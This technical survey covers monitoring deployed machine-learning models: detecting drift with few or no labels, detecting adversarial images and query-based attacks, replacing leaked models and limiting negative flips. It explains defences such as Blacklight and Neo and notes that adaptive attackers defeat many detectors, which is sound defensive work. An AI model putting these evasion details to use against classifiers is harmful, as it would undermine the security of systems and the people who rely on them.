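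For example, a language model could read the notes of 1,500 patients and guess who died after going home, while staff find out what happened to another 100 patients. The risk model's error rate among the 1,500 is 8% when measured against the guesses. Among the 100, it is 15% when measured against the true outcomes but only 10% against the guesses. The guesses therefore understate the error rate by 5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 8% + 5% = 13%.

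The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the guesses are poor, so Zhang and colleagues can keep the limit on false alarms without assuming anything about the model that makes the guesses. Better guesses make the estimate less variable, which tightens the lower bound and triggers the alarm earlier. The method also multiplies the guesses' contribution by a weight η, which it recalculates from earlier data. When the guesses have been only weakly related to the true errors, η falls towards zero and the method relies almost entirely on the true outcomes.

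In each period, the patients with known outcomes must be a random sample from the same population as the other patients. A hospital that followed up only patients who returned to its clinic would break this condition, and the correction would be biased by the difference between returning patients and everyone else.

The method had a modest advantage in the experiments. Zhang and colleagues monitored an image classifier while gradually adding noise to its images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The error crossed the limit at step 600. Their method raised the alarm at about step 760, while the test that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, so their method shortened the delay by about a fifth.

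They also monitored a small language model answering questions, some of them medical. After they switched to harder questions, the error crossed the limit at step 280, and the alarm came at about step 500 instead of 530. When GPT-4.1, a stronger model, made the guesses, the alarm came at about step 450. Their default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, far more than most hospitals would accept, and lowering that chance would delay every alarm.

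### Deciding when to pay for outcomes

A hospital with a limited budget for follow-up also has to decide when to spend it. The patients' records cost nothing extra because the model already uses them as inputs. Cao studies how much these free inputs, or covariates, can speed up detection when only the outcomes cost money. In this design, a change in the inputs can prompt the hospital to pay to learn more outcomes, but only bets on true outcomes can raise an alarm, so a harmless change in the patients does not count as evidence against the model.

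Suppose the hospital may follow up 1% of patients while the model is safe, and it picks every hundredth patient. If the model deteriorates just after one of these patients, the next 99 pass before the hospital gets any evidence. Cao proves that more elaborate schedules cannot avoid this cost if they depend only on past outcomes. Let b be the share of patients whose outcomes the hospital can buy, and let h be the average growth in the logarithm of the best bet, 0.044 in the example above. In the worst case, and ignoring smaller terms, the delay is at least

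ln A / h + 1/b patients.

The first term is the time needed to gather evidence even if every outcome were available, and the second is the wait for the first outcome after the change. With A = 200,000, an error of 20% and a 1% budget, the two terms are about 275 and 100 patients. If the deterioration comes with a clear change in the inputs, a monitor that tracks them can start obtaining outcomes almost at once, which removes most of the second term. The exact result applies to large A, with the budget shrinking as A grows, and to one simple kind of input change. Cao's paper is a single-author preprint, and Cao acknowledges using language models in developing the proofs.

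The practical gain can be much larger than 1/b, because real schedules fall short of the theoretical limit. Cao trained two models on census survey data from California, one to predict income and the other to predict travel time, then switched to data from states where the models had higher error. The best of three schedules based only on past labels took 3.4 to 19.5 times as long to detect the change as the monitor that tracked the inputs, with the widest gap at the smallest budget.

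Watching the inputs also has two drawbacks. First, it can miss a rise in error that leaves the inputs unchanged. When Cao increased the travel-time model's error in this way, with a labelling budget of 0.2%, the input-based monitor raised no alarm within 200,000 cases in any of 500 runs. A schedule based on past labels missed the change in only 2 of the 500 runs, and a combination of the two methods missed it in 49. Second, watching the inputs can waste labels. When the income model moved to data from Washington, DC, its error fell from 17.1% to 14.9%, but the monitor requested more than 99% of the labels because the inputs had changed. The budget applies only while the data resemble the original data, so a hospital would also need a fixed limit on how many cases it follows up after a change.

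### Disagreement as a substitute for outcomes

If the hospital has no recent outcomes, it can look for patients whose risk is uncertain given the training data. Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring (D3M), from *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, compares the deployed model with many slight variants of it. If the variants agree with the model on familiar patients but often disagree with it on new ones, its predictions for the new patients are less well supported by the training data.

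First, the developer trains a neural network whose last layer produces a probability distribution over scores for each answer instead of one fixed score. The deployed model predicts by averaging over this distribution, while each variant uses scores drawn from it at random.

The developer then measures how much disagreement is normal, using a random batch of held-back patients from the training period, whose outcomes are not needed. Each variant draws its own prediction for every patient in the batch. The developer calculates the share of patients on which each variant disagrees with the deployed model and keeps the largest share. Repeating this for many batches shows how the largest share varies when nothing has changed.

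Once the model is in use, the hospital does the same with a same-sized batch of new patients. Suppose it sets α at 5%, and the largest disagreement was below 18% in 95% of the calibration batches. If one of the variants disagrees with the deployed model on 26% of the new patients, the hospital raises an alarm. This check does not require the original patients' records, which helps where privacy rules limit how long the hospital can keep them.

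Unlike the sequential test, D3M does not limit false alarms over the whole period of use. With weekly checks at this setting, the hospital would get two or three false alarms a year on average.

The theory behind D3M assumes that the true labelling rule, which gives the right answer for each patient, has not changed. If the model's error has risen, that rule must disagree with the model more often on new patients than on old ones. So if the class of models under consideration includes the true rule, at least one accurate model in it will show this increase. But more disagreement does not prove that the model's error has risen, because the variants that disagree with it may be wrong instead.

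The paper gives a condition under which more disagreement would prove more error, but no real shift can satisfy it. Let κ be an upper limit on how much the probability of any group of patients differs between the old and new populations, and let ε be the deployed model's original error. The condition requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε). But the patients on whom two models disagree are themselves a group, so their share cannot rise by more than κ. A D3M alarm is therefore evidence that the model is seeing unfamiliar kinds of patients, but only outcomes can establish whether its error has risen.

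The paper's guarantee applies to problems with two possible answers and to an idealized version of D3M that searches every model with low enough error on the training data. If disagreement has not risen for any of these models, the false-alarm rate is at most α plus a term of order exp(−nε₀² + d), where n is the number of training cases, ε₀ is a safety margin on the error, and d measures how flexible the class of models is. For a large neural network, d may be too large for the bound to limit the false-alarm rate. The practical version tries only random variants of the last layer, so it can miss a model that the ideal search would find.

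Even with unlimited data, the idealized version of D3M can fail. If the deployed model was poor from the start, models of similar accuracy may already disagree with it so much on the old patients that the largest disagreement is no higher on the new ones. In that case, it detects the deterioration about as rarely as it raises false alarms.

### D3M on clinical data

The clinical results depend heavily on the task. When a model examined lymph-node slides from different hospitals for the spread of cancer, D3M detected the model's deterioration in 89% of tests with batches of 10 images and 99% with batches of 50. On a small heart-disease dataset, also from several hospitals, it detected deterioration in only 38% of tests with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, and these rates varied widely between runs. A classifier trained to distinguish old patients from new ones reached 98% with 50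 patients. All these tests allowed a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The researchers also trained a 14-day mortality model on general internal medicine patients from before 2018 and applied it to each later half-year. Its performance barely changed, and D3M raised few alarms, while other detectors raised more. In another test, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed in patients of other ages. Performance dropped clearly as the share of patients outside the training range grew, and D3M and the other methods all detected the drop.

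D3M raised no alarm during a real but harmless drift, and it raised one for a harmful shift that the researchers had constructed. The experiments on the mortality model did not include a harmful drift that arose naturally over time, which is the case a hospital would most want to know about.

### Predicting where the model will be wrong

A hospital with outcomes from past patients can instead train a second model to predict the first one's errors. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, use such an error estimator with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. They argue that errors can be easier to predict than outcomes, for example when a model does well overall but badly in a few recognizable groups. If the mortality model is unreliable for dialysis patients, the estimator can learn to flag them, and the share of flagged patients will then rise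 if the hospital admits more dialysis patients.

The estimator's predictions are often inaccurate, so Amoukou and colleagues use them only to separate probable high errors from low ones. They use past patients with known outcomes to set two cutoffs, one for what counts as a high error and one for when to raise a flag. They pick the pair that catches the most high errors while keeping the share of false flags below a limit, such as 20%.

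Suppose the model had high errors on 20% of past patients. The estimator flagged 18% of all past patients, 15% with high errors and 3% with low ones. On the ward, the share of flagged patients later rises to 30%. If at most 3% of patients are still flagged wrongly, then at least 27% have high errors. The hospital can raise an alarm if this lower bound exceeds the original 20% by more than the statistical margins and the tolerance. A more sensitive version compares the 27% with the 15% that the estimator correctly flagged in the past.

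The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that wrong flags do not become more common than they were among past patients, which the hospital cannot check without outcomes. If the ward begins to admit patients whom the estimator flags as difficult but whose outcomes the mortality model predicts accurately, the assumption fails and the alarm may be false. Amoukou and colleagues do not claim that the assumption always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests.

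In experiments with artificial shifts on four datasets, one of them from a US health survey, the method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Using the estimator's predictions without the cutoffs detected 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were false. The estimators explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors, so a weak estimator can still be useful.

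The method caught fewer natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained income models on 2014 data from each US state and tested them on the other states over five years. The method detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. They counted any increase in error as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have been too small to matter. Still, a hospital could not take the absence of an alarm as evidence that its model was sound.

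### Deterioration that leaves the inputs unchanged

Detecting pure concept drift, such as the fall in the city-centre flat's price during the pandemic, requires labels. On the ward, a new treatment might halve the death rate from an infection while the mix of patients and their recorded symptoms stay the same. The mortality model would continue to predict the old death rate.

A label-free monitor cannot distinguish this ward from one where nothing has changed, because it calculates its alarm from the inputs, either directly or through the model's predictions, the disagreement among the model's variants or the estimated errors. If the inputs have the same distribution before and after the change, the alarm is equally likely before and after. The monitor therefore detects the deterioration exactly as often as it raises false alarms, even with a larger batch or a better neural network.

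These monitors can also miss deterioration when the inputs do change. The mix of patients might shift towards groups the model used to handle well, just as a new treatment makes its predictions for those groups wrong. An error estimator trained on past patients would then show an improvement. A monitor might also raise an alarm because of a harmless change in the inputs that coincides with concept drift. The hospital would be right to investigate, but the alarm would give no information about the real cause of the deterioration.

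A few true outcomes make concept drift detectable, but detection still takes time. Zhang and colleagues' correction works under concept drift because the confirmed outcomes show that the guesses have become wrong. Cao proves that monitoring the inputs cannot shorten the delay when the inputs do not change, so a monitor with a small budget cannot avoid the 1/b term. A hospital that expects treatments or diseases to change should therefore always follow up some randomly chosen patients, even when its label-free monitors raise no alarm.

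### Models that adapt during use

Some models adjust themselves to new data without using outcomes, which is called test-time adaptation. A mortality model might change some of its weights after each batch of patients to suit a new laboratory's measurements. The monitor then has to track a model that keeps changing, and the adaptation itself may have caused any deterioration it detects.

When outcomes are available, the betting test can handle a model that is updated over time. Each bet concerns only the next patient, and the limit on false alarms holds as long as the chance of an error on that patient, given everything that has happened so far, is at most τ. The hospital has to score each patient with the version of the model that made the prediction, because the latest version has already adapted to earlier patients.

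Without outcomes, the monitor again needs a substitute for the true errors. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended sequential risk monitoring to this setting. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method needs assumptions about the error rates of the models that supply the missing labels. When they applied the method to their image classifier, it raised no alarm during the period they studied, although the error had passed the limit. Their classifier was not adapting, so the result is stronger evidence of the difficulty of monitoring without labels than of how well the method handles adaptation.

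Adaptation may also make a model's confidence a poor substitute for observed outcomes. Some procedures adjust the weights to make predictions more confident. If confidence rises but accuracy does not, a monitor that treats low confidence as a sign of error will wrongly show an improvement.

### Healthier patients or a broken laboratory link

A software fault can look like a change in the patients. Suppose the model uses each patient's number of abnormal blood results, and the average suddenly falls. The ward may be admitting healthier patients, or a failed link to the laboratory may be entering zero for half the patients. Leest and colleagues show that estimates of a model's current performance can be badly wrong if they are based on the wrong cause.

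Importance weighting, a common estimate, assumes that the population has changed. It gives more weight to past patients who resemble the current ones and measures the model's error on the weighted group. If the laboratory link has failed, the method gives extra weight to past patients who really had no abnormal results, and these patients were healthier than many of the current patients recorded with a zero.

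A second estimate, based on optimal transport, assumes that the records have changed but the patients have not. It matches each current record to a past one and uses the past patient's outcome. If the current patients really are healthier than the past ones, the matched outcomes will be worse than the actual ones.

Leest and colleagues compared both estimates on a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service. They simulated a fall in actual listening, a software fault that set activity to zero for half the users, and both together. The table gives the average gap between the estimated and true F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1.

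| Cause of the change | Assume nothing changed | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Software fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, the operator would have done better to assume that performance had not changed.

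Their own approach, counterfactual model testing, recreates both changes on past cases with known outcomes. The hospital would check its software logs to find which fields failed and for what share of patients. It would then blank the same fields in past records, adjust the mix of past patients to match the current one, and run the model on the altered records. To estimate how much a repair would help, it would restore the blanked fields, keep the new mix, and run the model again.

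In experiments with simulated faults on real data, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. The hospital can use the second estimate to decide which faults to repair first, since a short delay in an important field may do more harm than a conspicuous fault in one the model hardly uses. The approach works only for faults that appear in the logs. Because it uses outcomes from past patients, it also cannot show that a new treatment has changed who survives.

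## Image classifiers under attack, and what goes wrong when they are replaced

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as road signs or types of skin lesion. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Operators can look for these attacks in individual images or in patterns across many images. An operator may replace the classifier if attackers obtain a copy of it or a better one becomes available. The replacement can mislabel images that the old classifier got right.

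### Checking each image separately

Rožanec, Anastasiou and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Beats Machine*, propose putting a model that detects tampered images in front of the model that classifies them. Their best results came from measuring how similar each image was to a plain white one and then using a clustering algorithm to group measurements that were close together.

Because hostile images are usually rare, most alarms are wrong even when the detector is good. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile queries and flags 1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million queries, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary queries, so only 95 of its 10,094 alarms are right, or about 0.9%. Catching all 100 hostile queries would barely change this figure. For half the alarms to be right, the detector could flag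 only about 1 ordinary query in 10,500.

The 95% may not last either. *Post-breach Recovery* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports that attackers who know how a detector works have defeated many published detectors.

Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns*, argue that acting on a detector for inputs that a classifier is likely to get wrong makes the classifier worse in normal conditions. They start with an idealised classifier that gives each file a score s, spread evenly between −10 and 10. The chance that the file is malicious is 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so the best rule is to call it malicious when s is above zero, which is right 93% of the time. They then add a detector designed for conditions in which the classifier is likely to get half of all inputs wrong. The detector flags every score within about 2.6 of zero, and reversing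 the classifier's decisions on those inputs lowers accuracy to 79%.

The loss occurs because the classifier is usually right even about difficult inputs. About 26% of scores fall in the flagged band, and roughly three quarters of those decisions are correct, so reversing them all creates far more errors than it corrects. Sending the flagged files to an analyst instead would avoid the new errors, but the analyst would have to check about a quarter of all files.

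### Attack campaigns

The same detector is much more useful during a campaign, when hostile inputs are common. If half of all queries are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of them and flags 1% of ordinary queries, 99% of its alarms are correct. Echauz and colleagues therefore recommend looking for campaigns instead of isolated hostile inputs.

They call an input clear if the classifier labels it correctly and turbid if it doesn't, whether or not anyone intended the error. They argue that an attacker's intention cannot be measured from an image, but that a campaign changes the number of turbid inputs and the distribution of their scores. Their monitor keeps two histograms of recent scores, one for each true class. In normal conditions, the histograms cross near the decision threshold, with most malicious files on one side and most harmless ones on the other. During a campaign, they can develop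 extra peaks and cross in several places.

The operator can then correct the decisions without retraining the network. The monitor smooths the two histograms and uses them to recalculate the probability that a file with score s is malicious:

P(malicious | s) = p₁(s)·π₁ / (p₁(s)·π₁ + p₀(s)·π₀).

Here p₁(s) and p₀(s) are the heights of the malicious and harmless histograms at s, and π₁ and π₀ are the shares of the two classes. For example, if most recent files with scores between 4 and 6 were harmless, the system starts to classify files in that range as harmless, even though the original rule would have classified them as malicious. Malicious files with those scores now get through, so the correction reduces the harm but doesn't restore the original accuracy. When the campaign ends, the same calculation brings back the original rule. The operator can also simulate likely campaigns in advance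 and store a correction for each.

Echauz and colleagues tested this on a handwritten-digit recognition network, which they used to separate ones from all other digits. On ordinary images, reversing decisions near the threshold raised the false-positive rate almost tenfold, as expected from the idealised example. They then simulated a campaign in which half the images were turbid, so the unmodified classifier was wrong half the time by construction. Recalculating the probabilities recovered much of its ability to separate the two classes.

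The second test used a malware detector that the researchers had deliberately weakened. It misclassified 855 of 4,000 ordinary files, or 21%. The researchers then added 1,036 altered files that it misclassified with more than 97% confidence, which raised the overall error to 37.5%. The correction again improved performance, but did not restore it to its original level.

The histograms require true labels, which in computer security may arrive in under a second or after several days. Without labels, an operator could count the scores near the threshold, much as margin density does, but none of the altered files in the malware test scored near the threshold. A correction based on last week's labels may also be wrong for this week's attack.

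### Looking for repeated queries

Black-box attackers usually submit thousands of slightly altered versions of an image before they find an adversarial example. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) detects these nearly identical images. In the attacks the paper examines on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, consecutive queries were on average 20 to 380 times closer to each other than two randomly chosen photographs were.

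Comparing every new image with every old one would be too slow. Li and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others on an ordinary server. Blacklight instead reduces each image to a short fingerprint, in four steps:

1. It rounds the pixel values, so that very small changes disappear.
2. It writes the values in one long row and takes every run of 20 consecutive values. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 overlapping runs.
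3. It converts each run into a number with a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same run but is practically impossible to reverse. The operator mixes in a secret value so that attackers cannot compute the numbers themselves.
4. It sorts the numbers and keeps the top 50 as the fingerprint.

Changing one value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 runs, so it usually leaves the fingerprint unchanged. Unrelated images share almost no runs, so their fingerprints have almost nothing in common. Blacklight flags a query if its fingerprint shares more than a set number of entries with any earlier one. Li and colleagues analyse thresholds of 25 and 40 entries out of 50. The operator clears the stored fingerprints every day or two to save space.

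Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four image tasks, stopping any attack that had not succeeded after 100,000 queries. On handwritten digits, it detected three of the attacks, on average, at the second query, one at the sixth and one at the nineteenth. It flagged at least 98% of the queries in four of the attacks and 62% in the other. When the system rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded.

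The share of queries flagged matters because a determined attacker whose account is blocked after one alarm can continue from another. Rejecting individual queries works whichever account they come from, and a false alarm blocks only one of an ordinary user's images. An earlier detector, Stateful Detection, also compared new queries with old ones but cleared its memory after each detection. It flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, and persistent attackers still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

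The base-rate problem is less severe here because one attack produces hundreds or thousands of related alarms, while false alarms on ordinary images should mostly be unrelated. But ordinary traffic may contain more near-duplicates than a research dataset, because people upload the same photograph twice and fixed cameras send almost the same picture every second. *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* points out that operators usually choose the similarity threshold by hand, with little theory about how many false alarms are unavoidable at a given detection rate.

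Li and colleagues also applied the method to text classification in the version they published in 2022. The five attacks in the original tests date from 2020 or earlier, so those figures are weak evidence about newer attacks. Blacklight also doesn't help against attackers who have stolen the model, since they can do all their trial and error on their own computers and submit only the finished image.

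### Replacing a leaked model

Shan and colleagues study what an operator can do after such a theft. Rolling back to an earlier version doesn't help, because the attacker may have that version too. Retraining on the same data is not enough, because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes. In their experiments, adversarial examples made with a stolen model fooled that model 97% of the time and its unprotected replacement 87%. Collecting new data may take too long, as with one set of about 10,000 skin-lesion images that took 20 years to assemble.

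Their system, Neo, trains each replacement on the original data plus a secret set of unrelated images. A generative network produces a different group of these images for each class, and the training treats each group as if it belonged to that class. In a simple version of the idea, a classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to label pictures of stop signs as "cat". No user is likely to submit those pictures for classification, but learning them slightly changes how the model responds to other unusual inputs. The next replacement uses a different secret set. The training minimises

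loss on the original images + λ × loss on the secret images,

where λ sets how much the secret images count.

Neo then uses the differences between versions to filter incoming images. An attacker who has only the old model will tend to produce images that suit the old model better than the new one. For each image x, the system takes the class y that the new model predicts and calculates

Δ(x) = max over leaked versions j of [ℓ_new(x, y) − ℓ_j(x, y)].

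Here ℓ is a model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to class y. Suppose the new model labels an image "truck" with 40% confidence and the leaked model does so with 99%. The losses are 0.92 and 0.01, so Δ is 0.91. The operator sets the limit on Δ from ordinary images, for example so that 5% of them exceed it. In tests on small photographs, ordinary images had Δ values close to zero and below 0.5, so the system would reject this image.

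After one leak, the filter caught at least 99.3% of adversarial examples on all four tasks while rejecting 5% of ordinary images. It becomes less effective as an attacker steals more versions and looks for images that fool all of them, because those images are less closely fitted to each version. On the small photographs, the average Δ for one attack fell from 1.62 after one leak to 0.60 after seven, when the filter caught 81% of the adversarial examples.

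Shan and colleagues count a replacement as successful if at most 20% of attacks on it succeed. The table gives the average number of leaks after which a replacement could still succeed, when the filter rejects 5% of ordinary images. The ranges cover three standard attacks. The last column gives the best result from four alternative methods the researchers adapted for comparison.

| Task | Accuracy of ordinary model | Accuracy of replacements | Leaks survived by Neo | Best alternative |
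|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 92.1% | 91.4% | 7.1–9.1 | 1.7 |
| Skin lesions | 83.3% | 82.9% | 7.5–9.8 | 1.7 |
| Faces | 99.5% | 99.3% | 7.9–10.9 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 78.5% | 77.9% | 7.5–9.7 | 1.4 |

The paper also gives 9.7 in place of the 9.1 for CIFAR-10, a discrepancy too small to affect the comparison.

A success rate of 20% is still high for many uses. An attacker who can keep trying will succeed after about five attempts on average, which might be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for a face-recognition system that controls a door. Rejecting 5% of ordinary images is also a problem. If 1 query in 10,000 is hostile, only about 0.2% of the rejected images will be hostile, even if the filter catches every hostile image. Neo still survived about four leaks under the attack it handled worst when the limit was set so that it rejected no ordinary images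 in the tests.

The researchers also designed seven attacks specifically against Neo. These attacks lowered the average number of leaks survived by at most 1.7, to 5.4 in the worst case, but the researchers expect that someone could design stronger ones. Each new filter must also run every leaked version on every image, so the time to classify an ImageNet picture rose from 13 to 91 milliseconds after seven leaks. Because the server holds all those versions, an attacker who first breaks in after several leaks obtains them all at once.

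Neo also depends on the operator noticing the theft and keeping the training data and secret images out of the attacker's reach. Its replacements are not certified in any of the three senses. Shan and colleagues prove that Δ must be large for successful attacks in a simplified case, where the losses near the altered image behave like those of linear classifiers. The proof helps explain why the filter works, but it does not cover the neural networks they tested.

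### How a better model can make new mistakes

The accuracies in the table are averages, so they do not show whether a replacement gets the same images right as its predecessor. A case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip. With m test images, the rate is

NF = (1/m) × number of images where the old model is right and the new model is wrong.

If a Neo replacement with 91.4% accuracy took over from an ordinary model with 92.1%, the negative flip rate could be from 0.7% to 8.6%. It would be 0.7% if the replacement repeated all the ordinary model's mistakes and made a few more, and 8.6% if all its mistakes were new.

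In *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates*, Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues (2024) measured such flips between seven published CIFAR-10 image classifiers trained to resist attack. In one case, the old model had an error of 14.66% and the new one 12.89%. For every 10,000 images, the new model corrected 511 mistakes but introduced 334 others, a negative flip rate of 3.34%. Users may notice the new mistakes more than the corrections, for example when a correctly tagged photograph suddenly has the wrong tag.

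Resistance to attack can flip in the same way. The researchers allowed an attacker to change each colour value in an image by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. A robustness negative flip is an image for which no such change fooled the old model but at least one fools the new one. They ran a separate attack on each model, because the change that fools one may not fool the other. They call the error measured under attack the robust error.

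Even when a new model had a lower robust error than the old one, about 2% to 6% of images were robustness negative flips, meaning that an attacker who had failed with them before the update could now succeed. These rates were measured with one strong attack, not with proofs that no harmful change to an image exists.

### Training a replacement to keep what worked

Sijie Yan and colleagues proposed positive-congruent training in 2021 to reduce ordinary negative flips. While the new model learns the right answers, a penalty also pulls its outputs towards those of the old model, with extra weight on images that the old model classified correctly. This method doesn't take attacks into account. Angioni and colleagues first extended it by training on adversarial examples, and then developed robustness-congruent adversarial training, which minimises

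Σᵢ max over allowed changes x′ of xᵢ of [γ·L(yᵢ, f(x′)) + α·D(f(x′), f_src(x′)) + β·1{old model is right on x′}·D(f(x′), f_old(x′))].

In this formula, f is the model being trained, f_old is the model it will replace, and f_src is a better, already trained model from which f starts. L is the ordinary classification loss, and D is half the squared distance between two models' outputs. The weights α, β and γ sum to 1.

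The training repeats two steps. For each image xᵢ, it first searches for an allowed change that makes the total in brackets as large as possible. It then adjusts the model to reduce that total. The first term trains the model to give the right answer yᵢ on the altered image. The second keeps it close to the better model everywhere, so that it doesn't lose the improvements that justified the update. The third pulls it towards the old model, but only on altered images that the old model classified correctly, because copying the old model's mistakes would serve no purpose.

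The researchers compared the methods on ten updates in which the new model had lower ordinary and robust error. They chose the updates with the highest rates of robustness negative flips, so the problem is probably smaller in a typical update. In naive replacement, the operator switches to the new model without further training. The table gives averages over the ten updates, calculated from the researchers' results.

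| Method | Ordinary error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old model | 14.2% | – | 42.2% | – |
| Naive replacement | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| Positive-congruent training | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| Positive-congruent training with adversarial examples | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| Robustness-congruent adversarial training | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

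Positive-congruent training gave the lowest ordinary error and the fewest ordinary flips, but it made the models much easier to attack. In the worst update, it cut ordinary error from 12.9% to 5.4% while robust error rose from 40.7% to 84.1%.

Robustness-congruent training removed about a third of the ordinary flips without a noticeable loss of robustness. It was much less effective against the robustness flips it was designed to prevent, reducing them by an average of 0.18 percentage points compared with naive replacement, or about 4 of the 2,000 test images. In three of the ten updates, these flips became more common. In eight of the ten, the method had the fewest flips of both kinds combined among the four replacement methods, but most of that advantage over naive replacement came from reducing ordinary flips.

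Part of the improvement may also come from the additional training, which the naive replacements did not receive. Angioni and colleagues did not test a model that received the same adversarial training without the penalties. All their experiments used CIFAR-10, and they leave malware and spam detection to future work.

They also prove that limiting negative flips does not slow learning in a basic sense. As the number n of training examples grows, the gap between the trained model's error and the lowest error possible under the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the usual rate without a limit. The proof assumes that training finds the best model available and that future data resemble the training data. It does not bound the flips in any particular update, so it is not a statistical certificate. An operator who wants one could run both models on a fresh random sample of labelled images,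 count the negative flips and apply Hoeffding's inequality. With 1,000 images and 20 negative flips, the upper bound on the negative-flip rate would be about 6% at 95% confidence. For robustness flips, the same calculation would cover only the attack used in the test.

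## A controller that chooses between recalibration, rollback and retraining

After an alarm, an operator still has to decide what to do. Retraining can repair many kinds of deterioration but is slow and expensive. Rollback is quick but helps only if the earlier version suits the current data. Lamaakal and colleagues designed a controller, Drift2Act, that automates this decision.

Drift2Act relies on a statistical certificate, here an upper bound on the model's recent error. It lets the model operate normally only while the labels show that this error is below a target, whereas the sequential tests on the hospital ward left the model in service until outcomes showed that it had deteriorated.

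### Signals and beliefs

The controller compares the latest 256 inputs with 2,048 from a period when the model worked well. It tracks three main signals:

- The change in internal representations, which is the kernel statistic described earlier for testing many features at once.
- The change in uncertainty, measured by the average entropy of the model's predictions. With two classes, a 99% to 1% prediction has an entropy of 0.06 and a 60% to 40% prediction has 0.67.
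- The change in calibration, or how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is 90% confident on a group of cases but right on only 78% of them, the gap is 12 percentage points. The signal averages such gaps over several levels of confidence, and it requires labels.

The full version adds a classifier trained to distinguish new inputs from old ones and a check for large changes within a single subgroup.

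The controller uses these signals to estimate the probability of each of four states: no drift, covariate shift, concept drift, and drift in one subgroup. At every step, it multiplies each state's previous probability by how likely the new signals would be in that state, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. It also allows for the chance that drift has just begun or ended.

Suppose the probabilities are 90% for no drift, 4% for covariate shift, 3% for concept drift and 3% for subgroup drift. The new signals are 14 times as likely under covariate shift as under no drift, three times as likely under concept drift and twice as likely under subgroup drift. The probability of covariate shift rises to about 35%, and to about 86% if the next signals are the same.

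The controller learns to recognise each state from 200 artificial episodes per dataset. To simulate covariate shift in tissue images, for example, the researchers changed the stain colours. For concept drift, they flipped the labels of images on which the model had low confidence. The controller must assign real drift to one of the four categories even if it resembles none of these episodes. As on the hospital ward, only labels can reveal concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

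### The bound and the actions

Each step brings one new case, and labels arrive 50 steps after the case. The controller therefore draws a random sample from a window of 1,024 cases that ended 50 steps ago. It normally requests 8 labels, but requests 32 if a signal is unusually high or the bound is close to the target, and 64 if the bound exceeds the target. The bound at step t is

observed error + √(ln(π²n² / 6δₜ) / 2n), where δₜ = 6δ / (π²t²).

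Here n is the number of labels in the sample and δ is the accepted chance that the bound ever fails, set to 5% in the tests. The formula is Hoeffding's margin with two additions. The n² allows the controller to decide how many labels to buy after seeing some of them, and the t² in δₜ divides δ among all the windows the controller will ever check.

The table lists the actions. The last three columns give the average fall in error, in percentage points, after 150 steps in the artificial episodes.

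| Action | Cost | Minimum wait between uses | Covariate shift | Concept drift | Subgroup drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibrate the confidence scores | 0.2 | – | 3.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Adapt the weights without labels | 1.0 | – | 7.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Request labels | 0.05 each | – | 2.5 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Hand selected cases to a person | 0.3 | – | 5.5 | 6.5 | 8.0 |
| Roll back | 1.5 | 400 steps | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
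| Retrain | 12.0 | 800 steps | 8.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 |

While the bound is at or below the target (20% in the tests), the controller may do nothing or take one of the first three actions. It scores each option by weighting the expected benefits by its current beliefs and subtracting the cost. If its belief in covariate shift is 86% and one unit of cost counts as much as one point of error, adaptation scores about 5.2 and recalibration about 3.0, so the controller adapts the model.

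When the bound exceeds the target, the controller hands cases to a person and schedules a rollback. If it has rolled back within the last 400 steps, it retrains instead, unless it has also retrained within the last 800. The controller does not use its beliefs about drift to make this choice, although they would be most useful here. Under concept drift, an earlier version has usually learned the same outdated answers as the current one. The table's six-point benefit for rollback under concept drift is therefore surprising, and the paper does not explain it.

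### One episode, step by step

For example, a model that looks for cancer in tissue slides might be wrong on 8% of slides from familiar hospitals but 40% of slides from a new hospital that uses a different stain. With a sampling margin of 5 points, the bound starts at 13%.

Within about 20 steps of the first new slide, the unlabelled signals rise and the controller starts requesting more labels. Its belief moves to covariate shift, and it adapts the model, but the adaptation doesn't help in this example.

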